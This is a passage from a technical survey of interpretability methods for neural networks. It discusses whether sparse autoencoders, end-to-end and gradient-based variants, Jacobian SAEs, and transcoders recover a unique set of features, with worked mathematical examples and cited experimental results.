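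$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of images.

In three settings that differed in model, layer or dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the pairing carried information. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7 failed.

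A formula for the same ratio at the edited layer helps to explain why. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the latents' activity across image patches, and $r$ the overall strength of the second latent relative to the first. The ratio is then

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Suppose $c = 0.7$ and the latents are active on exactly the same patches in the same proportions, so $\rho = 1$. The ratio is lowest at $r = 0.7$, where it is 0.51, still twice Li's limit. With equal strengths, a pair passes only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. This calculation covers only the edited layer, but it correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore lenient, since it accepts pairs that add clearly different vectors to the layer.

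### Many bases for one subspace

When a latent does not reappear in a new SAE, the new SAE may have missed that part of activation space, or it may represent the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of the second case. They placed 80 features in generic directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The first 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time.

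The 20 directions in the plane form a dictionary with a very low spark. As in the earlier example of two features that always occur together, the data may determine the plane but not which directions in it the generator used.

GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. The main directions of the subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents account for another run's unstable latents almost as well as the other run's own main directions do. This suggests that the unstable latents are not just noise. But the shared subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 (59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions), which is large enough to allow a great many dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

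*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that several latents may share a small subspace because some concepts, such as temperature, colour or age, vary continuously. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or curved surface, which the paper calls a manifold. These shapes also affect the model's behaviour. For example, gradually moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations towards the centre of the "Thursday" activations gradually changed the predicted words.

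An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that together span its subspace, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each cover a small region. Bhalla and colleagues find that trained SAEs often mix the two, and argue that several bases or tilings can be equally valid.

The three directions from the first section, spaced 120 degrees apart, make this concrete. They can reconstruct any point on a circle with at most two active latents. If we turn all three by 60 degrees, we get

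$$(-1,\ 0), \quad (0.5,\ -0.87), \quad (0.5,\ 0.87).$$

If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the second dictionary has exactly the same reconstruction error and average penalty as the first. No latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other, so by the usual matching rules the two share no features. Neither run has failed, and more data would not help to choose between them.

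The usual measures can also hide this ambiguity. If two dictionaries each have twelve directions spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and one dictionary is rotated by 15 degrees, every latent has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its nearest counterpart. All of them count as matched by direction, even though each covers a different arc than its match.

One response is to compare planes or manifolds instead of single directions. This enlarges $\mathcal{H}$, the group of transformations ignored in the definition of statistical identifiability, to include rotations within a subspace. Dictionaries then agree more easily, but their agreement no longer supports claims about individual latents.

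It is unclear how much of the instability in language models this explains. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found respond mostly to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, which do not obviously vary along a curve as temperature does.

### Agreement between different networks

Two networks may have different numbers of dimensions, so their directions cannot be compared directly. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead run the same text through two language models and pair the latents whose activity correlates most strongly.

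They then test whether the paired latents are arranged similarly in the two spaces. Their main measure, SVCCA, finds linear combinations of each model's coordinates that rise and fall together across the paired latents. A score near 1 means that a linear map can turn the main structure of one arrangement into that of the other. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random. A second measure compares the distances between latents, so it allows rotations but not arbitrary stretching. It gave only 0.195, still far above the random score of 0.0004.

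These scores cover only a selected minority of the latents. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, kept only pairs whose latents shared a keyword among their top tokens, and removed pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. They expect different models to have similar subspaces, not identical lists of features, and their measure suits this weaker claim. Because SVCCA ignores linear changes of coordinates, a high score does not show that the individual directions are the right ones.

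The later match between the two embedding models of Peng and colleagues was also partial, covering 8% of the latents in the largest Gemini dictionary. Li describes another approach, which trains one SAE on several vision models at once. The shared code aligns the models' concepts by construction, so the method itself produces part of their agreement.

### Agreement about the data or about the network?

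If there is a unique correct set of features and training finds it, SAEs trained from different seeds must agree. When two SAEs trained on Llama share only 30% of their latents, at least one of them is not the complete and correct list of features.

However, agreement is not sufficient, and it is easy to produce by accident. Training twice with the same seed and data would give perfect agreement. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to earlier findings of matching features in adjacent layers.

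Dictionaries trained on different networks can be correct without finding the same features. For example, two networks can learn modular addition, one with Fourier transforms and the other by adding and then subtracting the modulus. Their internal variables would differ, so correct decompositions of them should differ too.

Agreement between networks also doesn't show that the shared features are internal variables. In Apollo Research's example, the point $(x, y)$ always lies on a circle. Suppose one network computes $x + y$ and another computes $x - y$, and both hold $x$ and $y$ in their first layer. SAEs trained on these layers could find the same set of arcs, with paired latents active on the same inputs, even though neither network computes an angle. The features would match because both networks received data from the same circle.

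The same ambiguity arises with language models, because they learn from similar text. A latent for days of the week found in two models may correspond to something both models use, or only to a regularity in the text.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic explanations could still score well. The stability must therefore come partly from the network's training, not just from the text passed through it.

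But a network may also learn to represent regularities that its later layers do not use. In the circle example, the SAEs could be perfectly stable and still miss the difference between the two networks. That difference is in the output weights, which are $(1, 1)$ in one and $(1, -1)$ in the other.

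## Does training on the network's output fix the dictionary?

Ordinary SAE training could give the two networks on the circle the same dictionary, because their activations are the same. A loss computed from the output can differ between them. For example, a reconstruction that gets $x + y$ right but $x - y$ wrong causes errors only in the output of the network that subtracts.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of training SAEs, which they called end-to-end, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They suspected that ordinary SAEs learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. Three of the four researchers worked at Apollo Research, which later published the critique of methods that ignore the rest of the network.

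### Three losses

Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer $l$ and $\hat x^{(l)}$ the SAE's reconstruction of it. Braun and colleagues compared three types of SAE with the same architecture and the same kind of L1 penalty. The local SAE is the ordinary one, with the loss

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert x^{(l)} - \hat x^{(l)}\rVert^2 + \phi \sum_i f_i,$$

where the $f_i$ are the coefficients of the code and $\phi$ sets the weight of the penalty.

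For the end-to-end SAE, they put the reconstruction into the network in place of the activation and run the remaining layers. If $y$ stands for the network's original next-token probabilities and $\hat y$ for the new ones, the loss is

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i.$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only if they are equal. Training changes the SAE but not the network, whereas an earlier method trained a sparse codebook and the network's weights together.

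Nothing in this loss requires $\hat x^{(l)}$ to resemble $x^{(l)}$. The later layers could therefore reach the right probabilities by a different route, for example through a transformation that the network normally uses for something else. To make this less likely, the third loss also compares the activations at later layers:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat x^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert^2.$$

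Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat x^{(k)}$ is the activation that the reconstruction produces at layer $k$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. "ds" stands for "downstream", so we call this type the downstream SAE.

### Fewer latents, and perhaps another route

The main experiments used the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. Braun and colleagues then selected one SAE of each type so that putting it into the network did similar damage to the predictions. (The network's own prediction loss was 3.139.)

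| SAE | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to preserve the network's predictions equally well. With around 40 active latents each, the local SAE increased the loss by 0.228, the end-to-end SAE by 0.099 and the downstream SAE by 0.124. Doubling the training or enlarging the dictionary did not noticeably improve the local SAEs, so they seem to use latents for things that matter little for the predictions.

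The latents give some idea of what these things are. Braun and colleagues drew a map that places latents with similar directions close together. In one region, the downstream SAE had latents for "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate latents for "led by", "killed by", "stop by" and so on. Another region, with many latents for late positions in a text, contained 91 latents from the local SAE and 18 from the downstream SAE. This fits Apollo Research's example of an SAE that divides text positions more finely than the network does, although the downstream SAE may have had other position latents elsewhere on the map. The downstream SAE had more latents in a region for the marker that begins a new text, with 48 compared to the local SAE's two.

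The end-to-end SAE had by far the largest reconstruction errors at later layers, while the downstream SAE's errors there were close to the local SAE's. Braun and colleagues take this as a sign that end-to-end reconstructions follow a different path through the network.

But a large error at a later layer does not prove that the computation changed. The residual stream can carry an error forward even if no layer uses it. Part of the error is also a difference in length. GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, so a reconstruction can be too short and still have nearly the right effect. At positions after the first token, the average length relative to the original activation was 0.92 for the local SAE, 0.56 for the downstream SAE and 0.31 for the end-to-end SAE. Correcting for length greatly improved the match at later layers, but the ranking of the three types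 stayed much the same. It therefore remains plausible that a different route through the network explains at least part of the difference.

### Which errors does the output reveal?

We can work out which errors an end-to-end loss penalises. Let $e = \hat x - x$ be the reconstruction error at the SAE's layer. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that $e$ causes in the logit of token $i$, the divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones is exactly

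$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\Delta}\big] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens, weighted by their original probabilities $p_i$. (Inside the brackets, $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm.) For small changes, the first term is approximately $\mathbb{E}[\Delta] + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$. The averages cancel and leave half the variance. This makes sense, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

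A small error changes the logits by $\Delta = Je$, where $J$ contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^{\mathsf T} G\, e, \qquad G = J^{\mathsf T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}\big)J.$$

Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence changes only its higher-order terms. An ordinary SAE penalizes an error $e$ by $e^{\mathsf T} e$, regardless of its direction, while an end-to-end SAE's penalty depends on how strongly the error changes the output.

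Suppose the network that adds has activation $x = (x_1, x_2)$ and uses $x_1 + x_2$ as the logit of one token, with the logit of the only other token fixed at zero. When both tokens have probability one half,

$$G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac18 (e_1 + e_2)^2.$$

The errors $(0.2,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.2,\ -0.2)$ both have a squared length of 0.08. For the network that adds, the first error gives a divergence of 0.02 and the second gives zero, because it leaves the sum unchanged. The two divergences are swapped for the network that subtracts.

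An SAE for the adding network no longer needs twelve arcs and can use one latent for positive sums and one for negative sums. But the divergence does not determine their directions. The first latent can point along $(1, 0)$ with a coefficient of $x_1 + x_2$, or along $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ with a coefficient of $0.71(x_1 + x_2)$, and the output is the same. With directions of length 1, the L1 penalty favours $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ because a push in that direction changes the output most. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so the two directions would do equally well under a pure end-to-end loss.

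If the network used $x_1 - x_2$ just as strongly for a separate prediction, the divergence near even odds would be

$$\tfrac18(e_1 + e_2)^2 + \tfrac18(e_1 - e_2)^2 = \tfrac14(e_1^2 + e_2^2).$$

This is the ordinary squared error apart from a constant, so end-to-end training would favor dividing the circle into arcs as much as local training does. The output can show that a network ignores a direction, but not that it treats two quantities separately if it uses both.

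In real networks, almost every direction has some effect on the output, but some have much more than others. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found that equally large changes to an activation could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on their direction. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes the same matrix $G$ as the network's own measure of distance between activations. It treats the difference between this measure and ordinary squared error as a limitation of standard SAEs, and leaves training that takes $G$ into account to future work.

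Braun and colleagues found that the direction along which activations at layer 10 of GPT-2 varied most had little effect on the output after the first token. This direction mainly distinguished the first token of a text from the rest. At later tokens, replacing an activation's component in this direction with the component from another text changed the output by a divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions. The downstream SAE reproduced the component well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but badly at later ones (0.262), while the local SAE reproduced it accurately at every token. On the map, a cluster of latents pointing partly away from this direction contained 593 from the local SAE and two from the downstream SAE.

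The formula with $G$ applies to small errors, and end-to-end SAEs often make large ones. Using the SAEs of Braun and colleagues, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations varying distances in the direction of each SAE's error. For end-to-end SAEs, the divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer was about 82. So an end-to-end SAE can place its reconstruction far from the original activation, as long as the network gives a similar output there.

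Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the directions of single latents. Among SAEs with about 30 active latents, end-to-end latents had the weakest effects, although one would expect them to have the strongest. They suggest that end-to-end directions are spread too evenly over the space, while real activations vary mostly along certain directions. Scale may also contribute, because the experiment added each direction to full-length activations. End-to-end latents normally contribute to a much shorter vector, in which a push of the same size has a larger effect after the network rescales it.

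### Less agreement between seeds

Braun and colleagues found that training with the pure end-to-end loss did not make separate runs agree. Two end-to-end SAEs from different seeds learned quite different features, while two local SAEs learned similar ones, as did two downstream SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the unstable latents of ordinary SAEs matter little for the network's predictions might suggest a different result, since a loss based on the predictions could be expected to remove those latents.

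They show this in a plot of how similar each latent is to its best match in the other run, but they do not state averages, so the result is hard to compare with figures such as the mean similarity of 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported. Their seeds changed the training texts as well as the starting weights, which makes the agreement between local SAEs more impressive. The end-to-end SAEs had fewer active latents than the local ones. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, fewer active latents meant more agreement, so a difference in sparsity is unlikely to explain the result.

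But sparsity and prediction loss hardly changed with the seed for any type of SAE. Braun and colleagues conclude that many different sets of end-to-end features can give the same output distribution. Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from stopping training too early, because the number of live latents the end-to-end SAEs needed was still falling when training ended.

Some of it may also be harmless. In the adding network, latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of zero, so a comparison of directions would call them unrelated. Yet a push along either has the same effect on the output. A fairer comparison for end-to-end SAEs would measure similarity with $G$:

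$$\frac{d^{\mathsf T} G\, d'}{\sqrt{d^{\mathsf T} G\, d}\ \sqrt{d'^{\mathsf T} G\, d'}}.$$

This equals 1 for the two latents. Li similarly recommends reporting, for matched latents in general, how many pairs have the same effect on the output alongside how many have similar directions. Braun and colleagues compared only directions, so we do not know how many of their unmatched latents had counterparts with the same effect.

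Why are downstream SAEs more stable? The extra term seems to bring back much of the ordinary reconstruction loss. Suppose no later layer reads or overwrites an error $e$. The stream then carries it to every later layer, and the extra term is

$$\beta\,\frac{L - 1 - l}{L - l}\,\lVert e\rVert^2.$$

The SAE is therefore penalized for errors that have no effect on the output, and part of its stability may come from matching activations rather than from preserving the output. The settings Braun and colleagues chose fit this explanation. They used $\beta = 2.5$ at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, where the downstream SAE dropped the direction that barely affects GPT-2's output.

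### Equal reconstructions, different codes

Suppose two SAEs give the same reconstruction for every input but divide it among different latents. The later layers receive only $\hat x$, so all later activations and output probabilities are also the same. Each error term in the three losses therefore has the same value for both SAEs, and only the sparsity term can distinguish them.

Output training therefore does not remove absorption. On the word "short", separate latents for $p$ ("starts with S") and $c$ ("short") give an exact reconstruction, and so does one merged latent, so both have a KL divergence of zero. The merged latent has the lower L1 penalty, so all three losses favour absorption. The same argument applies to "blue square".

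When the penalties are also equal, training has no basis for choosing between the dictionaries. Even if a network were extremely sensitive to every point on a circle, the two dictionaries of three directions, one rotated 60 degrees from the other, would still score equally.

In practice, SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, and two dictionaries rarely make the same errors. Training on the network's output can then favour the dictionary whose errors change that output less, such as one that separates the text positions the network treats differently. Training on the output helps less as reconstruction improves.

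### Fine-tuning an ordinary SAE

End-to-end training took Braun and colleagues two to three and a half times as long as local training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit for predictions. An SAE first trains on reconstruction alone. For the last 25 million tokens, it uses the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

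where $\alpha$ changes with each batch so that both terms have equal weight. In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original network and the network with the SAE in place. It usually matched or beat training with both terms from the start, though not when only 20 latents could be active.

The improvement seems to come from a fairly simple correction, since more than half of it remained when Karvonen allowed only a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights. Such a change can shift each decoder direction only by a vector from the same plane, so it cannot replace thousands of features with unrelated ones. If two ordinary SAEs have different features before fine-tuning, there is little reason to expect this kind of correction to make those features match.

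Karvonen did not test this with different seeds. He compared each SAE's weights before and after fine-tuning, and in three of four configurations the decoder changed more than the encoder. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a similar experiment that fine-tuned only the decoder, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. Fine-tuning only the decoder leaves every code unchanged, so it can't resolve a disagreement about which latents are active.

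SAEs that Karvonen trained with both terms throughout predicted text about as well as the fine-tuned ones but scored notably lower on several other tests. One measured absorption, where we would expect a lower score from the argument about "short" if output training doesn't protect against it. Another tested whether editing latents could change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others. Karvonen suggests that the two kinds of SAE may have found fundamentally different features that preserve the output equally well.

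He offers two explanations for the low scores. Training on the output requires whole passages of text, so neighbouring tokens end up in the same batch, and this may harm the SAE. Alternatively, the features may be closer to what the network uses but harder for people to recognise, which would lower their scores on these tests. The prediction loss was similar for both kinds of SAE, so it does not help decide between these explanations.

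*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and trains small additions to the network's weights so that the network works better with that SAE. This improves predictions, but because the method changes the network rather than the dictionary, we can't use it to determine which dictionary was right for the original network.

### Using gradients to choose latents

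Olmo and colleagues kept the ordinary reconstruction loss and changed how the SAE selects its active latents. Instead of ranking latents by their readings $z_i$, as a TopK SAE does, their gradient SAE ranks them by

$$z_i\big(1 + \gamma\,|d_i \cdot g|\big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the network's prediction loss with respect to the activation. The factor $|d_i \cdot g|$ estimates how strongly a small push along the latent's direction would affect the prediction. With $\gamma = 10^5$ and typical values of 2 to 3 hundred-thousandths for this factor, a latent's reading counts for about three or four times its size. A latent with a reading of 1 can therefore displace one with a reading of 2 that has no effect.

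The prediction loss is a sensible choice here because the KL divergence has zero gradient at the original activation. The prediction loss and the KL divergence are closely related, since the average of $(d_i \cdot g)^2$ is $d_i^{\mathsf T} G\, d_i$ if the next tokens occur as often as the network predicts.

Gradient SAEs damaged GPT-2's predictions slightly less than TopK SAEs did. When Olmo and colleagues pushed activations along a latent's direction, the probability of the tokens associated with that latent rose more than five times as much for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs. Human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally interpretable. Olmo and colleagues did not compare dictionaries trained from different seeds, so their experiments do not show whether using the gradient makes the dictionary more reproducible.

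The ranking also doesn't protect against absorption. If $p$ and $c$ both push the prediction loss in the same direction, the merged latent for "short" scores higher than either separate latent. Olmo and colleagues point out that a network may respond weakly to small changes around an activation but strongly to larger ones, and a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of the larger changes.

### Penalising connections

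To choose between codes with the same reconstruction, a loss has to depend on the latents themselves. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK SAEs together, one on the input of a feedforward layer and one on its output. Besides the two reconstruction errors, their loss contains

$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial s^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial s^{\text{in}}_j} \right|,$$

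where $s^{\text{in}}$ and $s^{\text{out}}$ are the codes. Each derivative shows how much an output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. With $k$ active latents on each side, at most $k^2$ derivatives are non-zero for a given token, which keeps the calculation manageable. Training a pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

Such a penalty can distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct an activation equally well with the same number of active latents. Suppose an activation contains two features with strengths 1 and 3, and each affects one output latent with a derivative of 1. If the input latents match the features, the derivatives add up to 2. Now rotate the two input directions by 45 degrees. The code becomes $(2.83,\ 1.41)$, which still has two active latents and reconstructs the activation just as well. Each input latent now affects both output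 latents, and the four derivatives of size 0.71 add up to 2.83. The penalty is therefore lower for the original features, provided the output latents stay as they are.

The penalty does not always favour the separate features. In the coloured shapes example, the output latents are blue, red, square and circle. For a blue square, separate input latents give two derivatives of 1, which add up to 2. A single "blue square" latent gives two derivatives of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The composed dictionary therefore has the lower penalty, although it has eight connections in total and the separate one has four. The penalty measures the connections in use on one input, whereas Apollo Research's definition concerns the graph for all inputs together, so a latent for each combination can make each case look simple while making the whole description longer.

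Even so, the penalty seems to respond to something networks learn. Farnik and colleagues found that the tables of derivatives were much sparser for trained language models than for the same models with random weights, and that the penalty reduced large derivatives more in the trained models. The interpretability scores of Heap and colleagues had not separated the two kinds of model in this way. Derivatives also predicted the effects of larger changes well. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1, against a typical value of 2.5, the derivative predicted the change in the output latent almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. Their main experiments do not compare seeds.

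*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses a loss that aims to preserve what newly fitted decoders can read from an activation. It explicitly does not guarantee that the network's own later weights can use the reconstruction.

Training on the network's output removes the ambiguity about directions the network ignores, in the sense that an SAE no longer has to use latents for them, and it reduces the ambiguity about where fine distinctions matter. It doesn't determine how to divide a reconstruction among latents unless it is combined with another preference, such as sparsity of connections. Without a reconstruction term, it also adds an ambiguity, because the reconstruction can change in any way that leaves the output the same. Training each of these SAEs with several seeds, and comparing the latents' effects as well as their directions, would show how much of this added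 freedom changes the explanation of the network.

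## Do transcoders and weight decompositions fix the features?

An ordinary SAE cannot distinguish networks that have the same activations but use them differently, like the two that processed coloured shapes. Researchers have tried to decompose the computation instead of the activations, either by training a transcoder to imitate one component of the network or by splitting the network's weights into parts.

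### From a layer's input to its output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed transcoders for the feedforward layers of language models. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d\, z(x) + b_d.$$

The difference is in the loss, which compares the result with the layer's output, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and not with its input $x$:

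$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x).$$

An SAE latent only has to help reconstruct an activation vector, whereas a transcoder latent is a hypothesis about part of what a layer computes. The transcoder latent links a pattern in the layer's input, given by its encoder direction, to an effect on the layer's output, given by its decoder direction.

This seems to sacrifice little quality. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda examined 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which was which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs of identical architecture in an image generator. At equal sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more accurate.

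The main benefit comes when researchers connect latents in different layers. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of a latent in one layer and $e_j$ the encoder direction of a latent in a later layer. The direct contribution of the first to the second is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

If $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.6$, the earlier latent adds 1.2 to the later latent's pre-activation when its own activation is 2, and 3 when its activation is 5. The connection strength is 0.6 whatever the text. With SAEs on either side of a feedforward layer, the influence instead passes through the layer's own neurons, so its strength depends on which neurons are active.

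The same multiplication works for the vectors that represent tokens. The tokens most strongly connected to one early latent in GPT-2 small included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from the weights alone that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

The connection strength also avoids one of the ambiguities in the residual stream. If we rotate the stream by $R$ and adjust the weights to compensate, $d_i$ becomes $Rd_i$ and $e_j^{\mathsf T}$ becomes $e_j^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}$, so their product $e_j^{\mathsf T}d_i$ stays the same. But the connection strength still depends on which latents the two transcoders learned.

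A variant called the skip transcoder adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output, so that the latents only have to supply the nonlinear part. This creates an ambiguity of its own, because for any number $a$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a).$$

We can therefore swap a latent that is active when $a$ is positive for one that is active when $a$ is negative, and adjust the linear map to compensate. The output is the same for every input, even though the two latents are never active together. Only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it is usually lower for the latent that is active less often.

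### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A network may build up one feature over several layers, and ordinary transcoders then need a similar latent in each. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder to avoid this repetition. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that feedforward layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output is

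$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$.

Replacing all the feedforward layers with these reconstructions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents. Its replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

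Other studies report very different figures. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, but the test used a small set of prompts written for particular tasks. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that ordinary and cross-layer transcoders both worked well in the late layers of an image model but did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Errors in early layers change what the later transcoders receive, so a good fit at each layer does not guarantee a good replacement model.

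To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They add an error term at each layer, equal to the real output minus the reconstruction, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt. The corrected model then matches every activation and output exactly. This match is not evidence for the latents, because any dictionary would achieve it. If a layer outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7, the error term is 3, and a useless transcoder that outputs 0 would get an error term of 10. The share of the output that comes from latents rather than error terms matters more.

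With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, each latent's reading is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier latent $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum, over every path from $s$ to $t$, of the products of decoder and encoder directions. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are tokens, active latents, error terms and possible outputs.

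For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for each word's first letter to latents that promote "DAG". The full graph is too large to read, so pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes and roughly 80% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Even the full graph does not show why the model attends to those words, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

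Because the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs on the original model. They shift its activations along a latent's direction and check whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. The changes generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations, but a different graph might have predicted the same changes.

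### The right output by another mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which a transcoder fits its training data but misrepresents the layer. The layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On sparse random inputs, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$, even with only 5% repetition. The layer itself does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder learns the extra latent because using one latent for $p$ instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty.

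We can see the mistake by changing the input slightly. Suppose the extra latent computes $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. For $x = p$ it gives the correct output, with 1 in each of the first three coordinates. If we lower the first coordinate of $x$ to 0.9, the first three coordinates of the layer's output are $(0.9,\ 1,\ 1)$, but the latent gives $(0.9,\ 0.9,\ 0.9)$.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. This largely removed the memorising latent in the toy model. He doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because he thinks superposition adds small derivatives that are only interference.

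Cross-layer transcoders can also wrongly leave out a step in the network's computation. The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the norm of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. If one latent writes a vector of norm 1 to each of two layers, this norm is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, while two latents that each write one of the vectors have norms that sum to 2. Training can therefore favour one early latent that writes to both layers, even if the network computes the second output from the first.

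*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network. The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each $1$ or $-1$. Its first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer computes whether both are true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Its early latents detected combinations of all four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer, kept both steps.

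The two kinds of transcoder also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence of the MIT software licence with "sell". The graph from ordinary transcoders included latents for lists of present-tense verbs and for words about selling. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder ran mostly from the earliest layers and looked like pure memorisation. Changing the verb latents made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in an invented licence, so the model seems to use something general about verbs here. But different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so the disagreement may not come only from the architecture, and nobody knows the true circuit.

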